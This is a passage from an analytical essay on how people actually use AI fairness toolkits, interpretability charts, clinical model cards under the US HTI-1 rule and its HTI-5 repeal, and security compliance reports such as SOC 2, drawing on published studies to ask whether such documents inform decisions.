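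The time limit may have encouraged copying, but participants said they would do the same at work. In the survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem. Only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for handling one. The survey was small and its respondents were volunteers, many of whom skipped questions, so these proportions may not hold across the profession.

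### How the display changed the choice

In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether the metric displayed affects which model people choose. They asked 24 practitioners to pick one of three models to flag toxic comments on a social media platform. All three used BERT, an early language model.

Model A was a standard version. The team trained Model B for individual fairness, which means treating similar inputs alike, so that "My friend is gay" and "My friend is American" get the same label. They trained Model C for group fairness, which here meant similar accuracy on comments that mention different groups. Participants chose a model after each of four stages.

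| What participants had just seen | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Accuracy on comments that mention particular groups | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Four sentences with the identity words swapped | 7 | 16 | 1 |
| Ten checks of their own | 9 | 11 | 4 |

In each of the first three stages, the most popular model was the one that suited the measure shown. Switching models can be reasonable, since people should change their minds when they learn something new. Participants who abandoned Model A had a good reason, because it kept the same label for only 50% of comments when the team swapped identity words, compared with 74% for Model B and 72% for Model C.

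The move from Model C to Model B is harder to justify. The two models had almost identical accuracy, and Model B was only slightly better on both the individual and group fairness measures. Yet after participants saw four sentences, the number who chose Model C fell from 12 to one. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so the effect of the latest display can't be separated from the effect of all the evidence so far.

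Participants also disagreed about which errors mattered most. Some wanted to catch as many toxic comments as possible, while others thought it was worse to remove harmless ones. A metric can show how often a model makes each error, but people have to decide how many harmless comments they are willing to remove to catch one more toxic one.

Buyers of chatbots may face a similar problem, since someone who opens only the copyright ranking in Microsoft's model catalogue may choose a different model from someone who opens only the toxic-language ranking. Ashktorab's participants, by contrast, had to look at several displays before their final choice.

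### Charts that explain a model

Interpretability tools show how much each input influences a model's predictions. Data scientists can use them to look for errors in the data or signs of bias. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use one of two popular tools to examine a model that predicted which Americans had earned more than $50,000 in 1994.

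The task contained six problems of the kind data scientists meet at work. In one, the researchers had changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the model's income predictions jumped at that age. Four participants noticed something odd. Another couldn't explain the jump but decided it made sense because the chart clearly showed it.

Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. They still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools partly because they were popular and publicly available.

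Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged, so that the least influential inputs appeared the most influential. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, which suggests they noticed something was wrong, but they were not detectably less willing to deploy it. Across the survey, about two thirds of participants leaned towards deployment, 18% leaned against it and 14% were neutral.

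Very few participants understood the charts. On three kinds of chart, the researchers asked them to describe the axis that showed an input's influence. Only 5.6% described it accurately for one kind, and 1.9% for each of the other two. About half did not understand the charts at all.

The survey participants did not face the consequences of a deployment, which may have made them more willing to approve one. Still, the findings are hard to reconcile with the caution about scores that benchmark professionals expressed to Hardy and colleagues. People may be more careful when they describe their work than when they do it, or Hardy's interviewees may have been more expert. In Kaur's survey, participants with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

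Design also mattered, as people read InterpretML's charts more accurately and with less mental effort than SHAP's. In a later paper, Kaur (2024) cites several studies in which practitioners or lay people misused or over-trusted interpretability tools, so the problem is probably not limited to these two tools.

### Do toolkits create a checkbox culture?

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners for *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023) to find out whether toolkits make people think harder about harm or give them a box to tick. Twenty had already used Fairlearn or AIF360. The other ten, who had no practical experience with fairness metrics, worked on a model to predict hospital readmissions, followed a tutorial on one of the toolkits, and then worked on a second model to predict patients' use of medical services.

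The tutorial led the newcomers, who had not naturally thought about fairness before, to discuss how the model's outputs might be unfair, compare metrics and consider remedies. One realised that bias could come from many places besides the data.

The toolkit may not explain all of the change, because the interviewers had also asked participants detailed questions about harm. Some participants said the discussion had changed their thinking more than the toolkit had. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed another group who had the discussion without the tutorial. They also found no sign that toolkits made people more or less likely to consider harms beyond unfair outputs, for example by asking whether a hospital should use such a model at all.

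Twelve of the 30 practitioners used the toolkits uncritically. They applied every available metric without asking what it meant, or declared a model satisfactory once it reached a threshold, often one they had chosen arbitrarily. They included six of the ten newcomers, four of the nine people with moderate experience and two of the 11 with the most. Experience may make people more critical, but people who think critically about fairness may also be more likely to stay in the field.

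How practitioners had learned about fairness also seemed to matter. About half of those who had learned mainly through code looked at all the metrics without considering what they meant. All ten who had spent more time with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines chose metrics to suit the case. Balayn and colleagues found no notable difference between Fairlearn and AIF360 users in how they thought about harm, which suggests that the user's background mattered more than the choice between these two toolkits.

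Participants' employers often set no requirements about harm and did not make clear who was responsible for it. Some practitioners did the work as volunteers. Many said they could point out a problem, but whoever had requested the model would decide whether to deploy it. *Harmful Impacts of ML* (2025), a later study by Balayn and colleagues, found no common standard in developers' concerns about harm or in what they did about it.

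Balayn and colleagues conclude that toolkits can both help and harm. An experienced practitioner who already asks what a metric means can use a toolkit to work faster and explain the results to business colleagues, but someone who doesn't ask can use it to produce a page of figures and do no further analysis.

Getting more people to use toolkits would not by itself solve this problem. In *From Expectation to Habit*, Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024) surveyed 181 people in the software industry about why they use toolkits. Respondents were more likely to intend to use a toolkit if they expected it to help them and if using it was already a habit. Habit was also the strongest predictor of how often they said they used one. Ease of use, colleagues' opinions and support from the organisation had no statistically significant effect.

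Voria and colleagues measured how often people use a toolkit, not how well, so the last result does not necessarily conflict with Balayn's interviews. A company could routinely run a fairness check without anyone deciding which metric fits. The survey also relied on self-reports from a single point in time, and calling something a habit is close to saying that one does it often, so the link between habit and use is not very informative.

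### Authority, time and access to affected people

In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits, including some with no software, to see what work the designers expected and who would do it. The toolkits mostly treated ethics as technical work for individual technical staff, even when they called for a wider range of people to take part. Few explained how to involve those people or deal with organisational politics.

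On this view, a data scientist could follow every instruction and still not know what to do when a manager insists on launching an unfair model. Wong and colleagues recommend that toolkits help users work with people from non-technical backgrounds and treat ethics as a problem for collective action. They studied the toolkits rather than the people using them, and they acknowledge that their earlier work led them to look for gaps between talk about ethics and actual practice. But their findings fit those of Deng and Balayn, who spoke to users.

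Defenders of toolkits can reply that critics are blaming software for the failures of organisations. No program can give a junior employee the authority to delay a launch, the time to investigate a problem or a meeting with the people the model will affect.

*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) gives good support to this reply. The team developed a fairness checklist through interviews and workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Work on fairness usually depended on a few committed individuals who noticed problems by chance. They were under pressure to release products quickly, and some feared that raising concerns would damage their careers. One participant described having to be an "annoying squeaky wheel" because there was no set point for raising objections.

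Many participants thought a checklist could help by making such objections a normal part of the job. One said this had happened with accessibility for disabled users. Teams had once released products despite accessibility problems, but now delayed releases to fix them. Participants believed that fairness would get the same treatment only if senior managers made it a priority.

They also worried that a checklist would encourage people to do the minimum. Several feared that teams would game numerical targets, so the final version has none. It asks teams to "scrutinize" a system's purpose and data for possible harms and to define their own criteria for fairness. This makes the list harder to game but also harder to enforce, because a manager can't easily tell a careful discussion from a careless one. Teams would also have to adapt the list. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a later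 paper on fairness checklists, Madaio, Chen and colleagues warn that general-purpose resources can lack the detail people need to use them.

One product manager suggested that a vice-president should see a quarterly list rating each manager's work on fairness green, yellow or red. The vice-president could then ask why someone was red and help them make time for the problem. But another participant said the company rewarded product managers for looking as though they had done the right thing. Managers rewarded this way would have a strong reason to get a green rating by the quickest means.

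Some items on the checklist would be difficult even for willing teams. Most participants thought it would be hard to consult a wide range of affected people because they lacked the resources or methods. Madaio and colleagues give the example of a predictive policing system whose designers consult the police but not the communities where officers will use it. Participants whose teams made products also said they tracked performance, revenue or the number of users after release, but not fairness. The study did not test whether the checklist improved any decisions.

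The reply is therefore largely right about authority, time and access, but it doesn't excuse the design of the tools. If most users copy the tutorial, its author in effect chooses their metric. Deng's participants changed their models to suit the software, and Kaur's made fewer mistakes with one tool's charts than with the other's. With little work, designers could make a toolkit show a case where two metrics give conflicting results and prompt the user to explain their choice. A company that only wants a pass mark could still ignore this warning, as some of Balayn's participants seemed to ignore those already in Fairlearn.

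A deployer may have some of what these practitioners lack. The school district can refuse to buy the tutoring model, and it can ask parents and teachers whether the record of who fell behind is accurate. But it may not have the predictions needed to calculate either metric. The vendor can calculate both but may not know the schools well enough to choose between them. If the vendor sends only a green mark for equalised odds, the people best placed to choose won't know that they could have used the other metric.

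## Whether anyone opens the documentation: model cards for clinical AI

When vendors send only a green mark, a government can make them disclose more, as the United States did with hospital software. From January 2025, companies that wanted federal certification for their electronic health records had to supply a detailed model card for each predictive tool they included. The government has since repealed the requirement, effective 28 December 2026, partly because it found no public evidence that anyone had used the cards.

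### What developers had to supply

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) introduced the requirement in a rule called HTI-1, which it finalised in January 2024. ONC's certification programme for health records software is voluntary, but developers had a strong reason to comply because nearly all acute-care hospitals outside the federal system use certified software, according to an ONC report cited by the California Department of Justice (2026).

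The rule covered tools such as an alert for sepsis or a score for a patient's risk of returning to hospital. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) puts the number of required items, which ONC called "source attributes", at 31. They included:

- who developed the tool and who paid for it;
- what it predicts, which patients and uses it suits, and which uses are out of scope;
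- its known risks and limits;
- its training and test data, and whether it uses demographic or social information about patients;
- how the developer validated it and how well it performed;
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it.

Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), they could put the plain-language description on the screen, behind a "drill down" or a link. A card could therefore comply even if a nurse had to leave the alert to find it.

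ONC expected the cards to help hospitals decide whether to adopt a tool and clinicians decide whether to use it. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, a guide from an association of health information professionals, lists fairness, appropriateness, validity, effectiveness and safety as the qualities an organisation would look for. Most of the 31 items suit the hospital's decision much better than the clinician's. A committee with a month to choose a sepsis alert can compare the training data with its own patients, but a paragraph on training data won't much help a nurse who has just received an alert work out whether the patient has sepsis.

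### The case for repeal

In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping the cards as part of a deregulatory package called HTI-5. It reported in the Federal Register (2025) that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator has accessed, recorded, or modified" a source attribute. It also found no public evidence that the cards had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data. ONC concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals and clinicians would find the information valuable when choosing a tool.

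ONC had also expected large benefits that did not seem to be appearing. In HTI-1, it had predicted that better information would lead hospitals to use more sensitive models for detecting sepsis, saving up to $3 billion over ten years. Meanwhile, developers complained that the requirements were costly, held back innovation and did not apply to technology companies outside the certification programme.

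The evidence on readership was thin. ONC cited a letter from the EHR Association, which represents the software developers, for the claim that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards. The association sent the letter in April 2025 to ask for deregulation, when the cards had been in use for less than four months. The claim may well be true, since clinicians are busy and the cards are technical, but the developers had an interest in making it.

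Better evidence was possible, because software can record how often people open a page. Elsewhere in the same proposal, ONC pointed to usage counts to show that clinicians rely on a feature for reconciling medication lists. Epic, one of the largest developers, had reported that its customers reconciled 66 million medications. ONC gave no such count for the model cards. The developers' test results it cited covered 2024, before the cards were introduced. The companies that could most easily count the cards' readers also had little reason to publish a high number.

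ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) opens by presenting the package as a way to remove "burdensome and unnecessary requirements" and give developers more time for what hospitals and doctors need. Nonalgorithmic reports three reasons for dropping the cards: clinicians rarely opened them during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice to Congress from its audit office, confirms that the rule takes effect on 28 December, except for three instructions that take effect on 1 January 2027.

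ONC gave way on other parts of the package. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) also reports that ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria but removed only 14 and revised seven. It still went ahead with removing the cards, although according to Nonalgorithmic a large majority of the public comments on them opposed the change. The EHR Association (2026) was pleased that ONC had adopted several recommendations from the association and others.

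Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports ONC's estimate that the rule will save $108.1 million a year, with a present value of $1.55 billion. The estimate covers the whole package, so it does not show what the cards cost. It mostly reflects developers' compliance costs, so it is not comparable to the earlier $3 billion, which was a forecast of savings from better sepsis detection that ONC no longer believes the cards produce.

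### Who the readers were

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) replied that model cards generally serve health systems' governance processes rather than individual clinicians at the bedside. Health systems ask current and prospective vendors for the cards when considering whether to adopt AI, and can use them to write guidance for staff. TechTarget reports that the American Hospital Association also opposed removing the requirement.

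If AMIA is right, counting how many clinicians read the cards would greatly understate the cards' value. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 clinicians and a five-person committee that approves AI tools. If each committee member reads the cards for ten tools in a year, the hospital's software will record 50 openings. That count will suggest that almost nobody reads the cards, even though five people will have examined every tool before it reaches a patient.

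This does not fully answer ONC, which mentioned administrators as well as doctors and nurses. ONC had also looked for results, such as a withdrawn algorithm or a local test, and AMIA named no hospital where a card had led to either. AMIA's account of how health systems use the cards is plausible and comes from people who work in those systems, but it includes no figures.

In August 2022, California Attorney General Rob Bonta began an inquiry into how healthcare providers dealt with racial and ethnic disparities in the commercial decision tools they used. Many hospitals told his office that they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors built the models, because vendors treated important information as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this affected bias.

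These hospitals were relying on the kind of assurance that a model card should let a buyer question. But the inquiry began more than two years before the cards became mandatory, so it shows that hospitals needed information, but not whether the cards supplied it or whether anyone acted on it.

Both letters also cite surveys. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important in a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. In an American Medical Association survey, 78% of physicians thought it would be useful to know how an AI tool's performance is monitored, and 72% said the same of performance and validation data. These figures are weak evidence of use, because people can value information that they never look up. The California Department of Justice reports that 36 health systems have deployed the coalition's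 model cards, which is somewhat better evidence but doesn't show whether the cards changed any decisions.

AMIA also argued that ONC had acted too soon. Developers had until the end of 2024 to add the cards to their products, and on 29 December 2025 ONC published its proposal to remove them. A hospital that already had a sepsis alert under a multi-year contract might have had no reason to open the card in that time. AMIA asked what literature review or monitoring ONC had done before concluding that the cards did not work. It added that developers had already paid to build them, so repeal would save only the cost of upkeep.

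If one year was too short to show that the cards had failed, it was also too short to show that they had succeeded. AMIA accepts that there is too little evidence to judge their effectiveness. To find out, ONC could have asked developers how often hospital staff opened each card. It would also have needed to know how many tools hospitals rejected, restricted or tested locally before and after the cards arrived, ideally compared with similar hospitals that did not yet have them.

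### Trust in an unread card

AMIA supported the cards partly because its physician members had repeatedly said that they would not trust a decision tool without at least the opportunity to assess how its developer had trained the model. It acknowledged that physicians "may not always access the information", but thought they would be more likely to distrust the tool's advice if the information were missing. This argument could equally be used against the cards, since it implies that a card could increase trust without being read.

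On this account, a card can raise a physician's trust just by existing. Suppose a hospital has two sepsis tools. One tool's card reports that it catches 80% of cases in similar hospitals, and the other's reports 30%. A physician who opens neither card has the same reason to trust both tools, and would trust both less, by about the same amount, if someone removed the cards. False confidence arises because the cards raise the physician's trust without helping the physician tell the good tool from the bad one.

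Requiring model cards by law can make a card's presence less informative. When cards are voluntary, a vendor with poor results has a reason not to offer one, so the offer can be some evidence that a tool performs well. If every certified product must have a card, its presence no longer helps a buyer tell good tools from bad ones.

Trust in an unread card could still be justified in two ways. The requirement might improve the tools, because a developer that has to disclose a weak result may fix the model or withdraw it. Or someone else might read the card and act on it. Airline passengers don't read maintenance records, but they have good reason to rely on the inspectors who do. Similarly, if a hospital committee has rejected several tools after reading their cards, the hospital's physicians have reason to trust the ones it approved.

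In a hospital where no committee reads the cards, a physician may feel the same trust with much less reason. Physicians may not know whether their hospital has a committee that reads them, and the link to the card looks the same either way. AMIA's defence therefore depends on the governance teams it describes doing their work. If they do, physicians are largely trusting those teams, and the hospital could support that trust more directly by telling staff what the committee checked and found.

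AMIA's remark is based on what members have told it, not on a measurement, and the laboratory evidence is mixed. Pfeuffer's green labels raised trust in products even though they reflected no testing, but the shorter of the two model cards in Bracamonte's experiment slightly lowered trust. Nobody seems to have tested whether physicians trust a tool more when it has a card they haven't opened. A fairly easy experiment could test this by giving three groups of physicians the same advice, one with no card, one with a link to a good card and one with a link to a bad card.

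### Epic's sepsis model

Reading the card doesn't help much if its figures don't hold in the hospital that relies on them. Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a well-known example. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before model cards were required. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's health system in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), which Bonta's letter also cites.

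Epic had measured the model's accuracy with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported values between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documentation, but Wong's team measured 0.63.

The team also examined what would happen if the hospital issued an alert whenever a patient's score reached 6, a threshold within the range Epic recommended. The results for 38,455 hospital stays were:

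| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it would have issued alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

Under HTI-1, the developer wrote the card. Epic's would presumably have shown its own figures, and a committee that read them carefully would have expected the model to perform much better than it did at Michigan. The card might still have helped a committee with the right expertise, for example by showing how Epic had defined sepsis or whether an outside team had tested the model. But nobody could have worked out from a document that the model would miss two thirds of the cases in a particular hospital, and finding that out took local validation by a university with its own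 data scientists.

Wong's results come from one health system and an old version of the model. *Epic Overhauls Popular Sepsis Algorithm Criticized for Faulty Alarms* (2022), from the health news outlet STAT, reports that Epic changed its definition of when sepsis begins and made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Those orders can make a model look better than it is, because a doctor who prescribes antibiotics may already suspect an infection. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it.

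The 2021 figures therefore don't describe the model that Epic sells today. Local training also weakens the case for relying on a single published figure, because if each hospital's version is trained on different patients' data, a national average on a model card may not match any of them.

A reader can find some other faults from the documentation alone. The California Department of Justice describes a tool that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed it in *Science* in 2019. The tool used healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had less access to care, so they tended to cost less than equally ill white patients, and the tool underestimated their needs. If a model card had listed the tool's output as "expected cost" and its purpose as "finding patients who need more care", an attentive reader could have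 questioned, without testing the tool, whether cost was a good measure of need.

A model card or an accuracy test may not reveal harm that comes from how a hospital uses a prediction. The University of California, San Francisco, used an algorithm to predict which patients would miss appointments, so that staff could book a second patient into the same slot. Poorer and marginalised patients had to share slots more often. If they were more likely to miss appointments, perhaps because they lacked transport, even an accurate model would have had this effect. The hospital could have avoided it by offering these patients a lift instead of double-booking them.

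### What hospitals check for themselves

If vendors' figures don't always hold locally, it matters how many hospitals run their own tests. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those had models from the developer of their health records software.

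Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. These figures may be too high, because the hospitals reported them themselves, and one that had tested only a single model might have said that it evaluates its models. Even so, 39% did not report a local accuracy check, the kind that exposed the problem with Epic's model in Michigan.

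Hospitals were more likely to run local evaluations if they built some of their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. A small independent hospital that buys a ready-made model is therefore less likely to test it, and seems to have the most to gain from a model card, which may be the best evidence available to it. But it is probably also less likely to have a committee with the time and knowledge to read the card, so even a mandatory card may go unread.

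The survey predates the cards, so it could serve as a baseline. If local validation rose faster in 2025 among hospitals whose software had the new cards than among the rest, that would be some evidence that the cards prompted more validation. But nearly all hospitals use certified software, so there may be too few hospitals without it for a good comparison.

After the repeal, hospitals can still ask for the same information. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 items into the purchase contract and requiring them again whenever the vendor updates the model. Large health systems can probably insist on this. AMIA worries that developers will charge extra for features they no longer have to provide, and smaller hospitals may not be able to pay. But buyers will learn more about a vendor from a voluntary card than they did from a compulsory one, because a refusal to supply it will be a warning.

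Hospitals will also have to watch how the tools perform in use. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from WISeR, a six-state Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians then approved more than half of the rest, raising the approval rate to 84%.

The AI wasn't necessarily wrong about all of those requests, because a cautious system might pass every doubtful case to a person. But no vendor could have put this figure on a model card before the pilot began. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to keep similar records of the alerts that staff override, the outputs they reverse and the time each review takes. For a sepsis alert, a hospital would also need to count the patients who developed sepsis without triggering it, because override records don't include missed cases.

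## How a compliance document loses its meaning: lessons from security

Many large companies refuse to buy software unless the vendor provides a document about its security. Their experience shows what can happen to a document once a sale depends on it. In the United States, this document is usually a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how a company protects the data it handles. AI vendors obtain these reports too, so a city that licenses a chatbot may have both a SOC 2 report and the safety grade on file.

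### From the buyer's demand to the buyer's file

Suppose a city's security office won't approve a vendor without a SOC 2 report. The vendor hires an accounting firm as its auditor and often subscribes to a compliance platform, software that collects evidence and shows progress on a dashboard. The vendor then lists its controls, or safeguards, such as closing a former employee's account within a day. The auditor should design a test for each control, examine the evidence and reach an independent conclusion. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The vendor sends the report to the city, where someone checks the date and the auditor's opinion, then files the report.

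Auditors usually test a sample. If a vendor handled several thousand requests for access to its systems, the auditor might check 25. If managers failed to approve 5% of the requests, the auditor would still have about a 28% chance (0.95^25) of finding no failures. The auditor also examines only the systems and controls that are in scope. Even a thorough Type II report therefore doesn't guarantee security, as IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out.

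Almost everyone in this chain gains from a pass and would have more work if someone found a fault. The vendor gets the sale, and the platform gets a satisfied customer. The vendor pays the auditor, who would like to be hired again next year. The city's security officer can close the file, and the colleague who wanted the chatbot can have it.

The residents whose data the vendor holds would benefit most if a fault were exposed, but they never see the report. The city would benefit too, but a breach might not happen for years, if ever, and the officer who accepted the report may have left by then.

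Professional rules are meant to offset these incentives by requiring auditors to be independent, and auditors who break them can lose their licences. But the vendor is a client of both the auditor and the compliance platform, and the platform may have its own arrangements with the auditor. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (2026) warns that these arrangements can threaten independence if they limit the auditor's freedom to set the scope, obtain evidence or report deficiencies.

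### What holding a report tells the buyer

A certificate is informative only if sound vendors are more likely to hold it than unsound ones. Suppose 700 of 1,000 vendors are sound, and 90% of the sound vendors and 80% of the unsound ones hold a certificate.

| | Hold a report | Hold no report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound vendors | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Unsound vendors | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

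Of the 870 vendors with a report, 630 (about 72%) are sound. The buyer already knew that 70% of all vendors were sound, so seeing a report should raise the buyer's confidence by about two percentage points. A buyer who feels 95% sure after seeing one is overconfident by about 23 points.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that a vendor is sound by the ratio of the two groups' chances of holding a report:

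$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.9}{0.8} \approx 2.6$$

Odds of 2.6 to 1 equal a probability of about 72%. If every vendor held a report, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the buyer would learn nothing from the report.

Persuading more sound vendors to get a report hardly helps. If all 700 had one, the figure would rise only to 74%. If auditors rejected more unsound vendors, so that 20% of them held a report instead of 80%, the figure would rise to 91%. The report's value therefore depends mostly on how often unsound vendors fail the audit, which buyers rarely see.

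A missing report is more informative in this example, because only 54% of the vendors without one are sound. But a city that refused to deal with them would exclude 70 sound vendors to avoid 60 unsound ones. Some of the 70 might be small firms that couldn't afford an audit.

The table leaves out the possibility that vendors may improve their security in order to pass. If requiring a certificate raised the share of sound vendors from 70% to 80%, buyers would be better off even if the certificate still barely separated sound vendors from unsound ones. A certificate can therefore raise standards without helping buyers choose between vendors, and the two effects need different evidence.

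### Security theater and audit as ritual

The security writer Bruce Schneier popularised the term "security theater" for measures that make people feel safer without doing much to make them safer. He thinks such measures can sometimes be useful. His 2007 essay *In Praise of Security Theater* gives the example of the electronic bracelets that hospitals put on newborn babies to prevent abductions. Abductions are so rare that the bracelets hardly change the risk, but parents greatly fear them, and a cheap bracelet brings that fear closer to the actual risk. By the same reasoning, security theater does harm when people are already too confident. A green badge might usefully calm an official who is irrationally afraid of chatbots, but it would do harm if the official was already about to approve a system without checking it.

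The accounting scholar Michael Power gave a broader account in *The Audit Society* (1997), which covers the spread of auditing into hospitals, universities and public services. Power described audits as "rituals of verification", which can comfort the people who rely on them without giving them much information about the work itself. Auditors can't observe everything an organisation does, so they often check its internal controls instead. Organisations respond by producing the records these checks require. When auditors miss a disaster, the usual reaction is to call for more auditing.

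This account explains a lot, perhaps too easily. It fits both a clean audit, which is comforting, and a failed one, which leads to more audits, so it's hard to say what result would count against it. Its most testable element is decoupling, in which an organisation's formal procedures diverge from its actual work. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this in 1977, arguing that organisations adopt some procedures because outsiders expect them, then keep those procedures separate from daily work so that they don't interfere with it.

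Suppose a vendor's policy requires managers to review their staff's access rights every quarter. A manager receives a list of 200 names and permissions, most of which they don't understand, and clicks "approve all" in half a minute. The platform records a completed review and marks the control green. Nobody has lied, and an auditor who samples the records will find every review done on time, but the former contractor on line 140 still has access to the customer database.

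The opposite can also happen, when the demands of the audit take over the work. Power called this colonisation. A security team might spend its week collecting screenshots for the auditor instead of fixing a serious flaw. The team would then be doing exactly what its paperwork describes, but customers might be less safe.

### Seals, scanners and written standards

The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of these badges meant to reassure visitors, were more likely to be untrustworthy than websites without one. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) compares the seal status of about half a million popular sites with the results of SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. Of the sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

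Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, meaning that dubious sites had the strongest reason to apply. A famous shop gains little from a seal because visitors already trust it, while a dubious site gains a lot. Careful checks would reject dubious sites and discourage them from applying, but when the issuer checks very little, they can pay the fee and get the badge. The difference between sites with and without the seal persisted when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. A rival seal from BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements, was a modestly good sign that a site was trustworthy.

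The two tests covered different things, which may explain part of the result. TRUSTe's seal concerned a site's privacy practices, and a site could follow its own published policy and still bombard people with email. Visitors who saw a badge with the word "trust" in it had little reason to know that. TRUSTe's checking also had problems. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it claimed to carry out. TRUSTe settled for $200,000.

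Businesses that handle payment card data must follow the card industry's security standard, and many online shops have to pass regular scans by an approved company. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019), Sazzadur Rahaman and colleagues tested six scanning services on BuggyCart, an imitation online shop they built with 35 vulnerabilities they could switch on and off. None of the six fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and the team found that shops could obtain certificates while they still had major vulnerabilities.

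The researchers then wrote a lightweight scanner and ran it on 1,203 real shopping sites, 86% of which had at least one violation that should have made them non-compliant. Some of these violations may never have led to the theft of a card number. But the study suggests that a high share of unsound vendors (80% in the hypothetical table) can pass even when a standard is detailed and a machine does the checking.

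BuggyCart is also a good model for testing any certificate. Because the researchers knew the shop's flaws in advance, they could see which ones the certifier missed, whereas a buyer who looks only at certified vendors cannot.

The standard itself may have gaps, which better scanners would not fix. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Rock Stevens and colleagues examined what could still go wrong in an organisation that fully complied with US standards for federal tax information, payment cards and the electric grid. They identified 148 security issues of varying severity. Experts at organisations that used the standards assessed 49 of these, confirmed 36 in their own environments and thought another ten could plausibly occur elsewhere.

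The experts reviewed only a third of the issues, so their high rate of agreement may not hold for the rest. The method also assumes that people treat a standard literally as a checklist. Compliance experts told the team this was common, but a competent security officer would fix some of the gaps unprompted. Stevens and colleagues found no clear process for reporting a flaw in a standard, so even an organisation that notices one may struggle to get it corrected for everyone else.

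### Audits that reduced harm

The US health department has said that software certification encouraged a false sense of security about health records. A certifier can confirm that a product is able to encrypt data or log who opened a file, but a hospital can still leave those features off or never read the log.

Research on breaches in American hospitals is more favourable to certification than this remark. In *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018), Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson studied hospitals that attested to meeting the first stage of "meaningful use", a federal scheme that promoted electronic records and required hospitals to protect data. They matched these hospitals with similar ones and compared how each group's breaches changed over time. Hospitals that attested had fewer external breaches in the short term, but the improvement did not continue the following year. Their accidental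 internal breaches rose at first and later fell. The study found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders.

This is fairly good evidence that attestation can accompany real improvement, but matching can't rule out every difference between the two groups. The mixed results also suggest that some hospitals made real changes. A hospital that installs new software and trains its staff to use it might well have more accidents for a while, whereas one that only filled in a form should see no change.

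The British government reports that organisations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92% fewer insurance claims. The five basic controls, which include firewalls and prompt software updates, are sensible defences against common attacks, so they are likely to help. But the figure almost certainly overstates their benefit, because organisations that bother to get certified are probably more careful in other ways.

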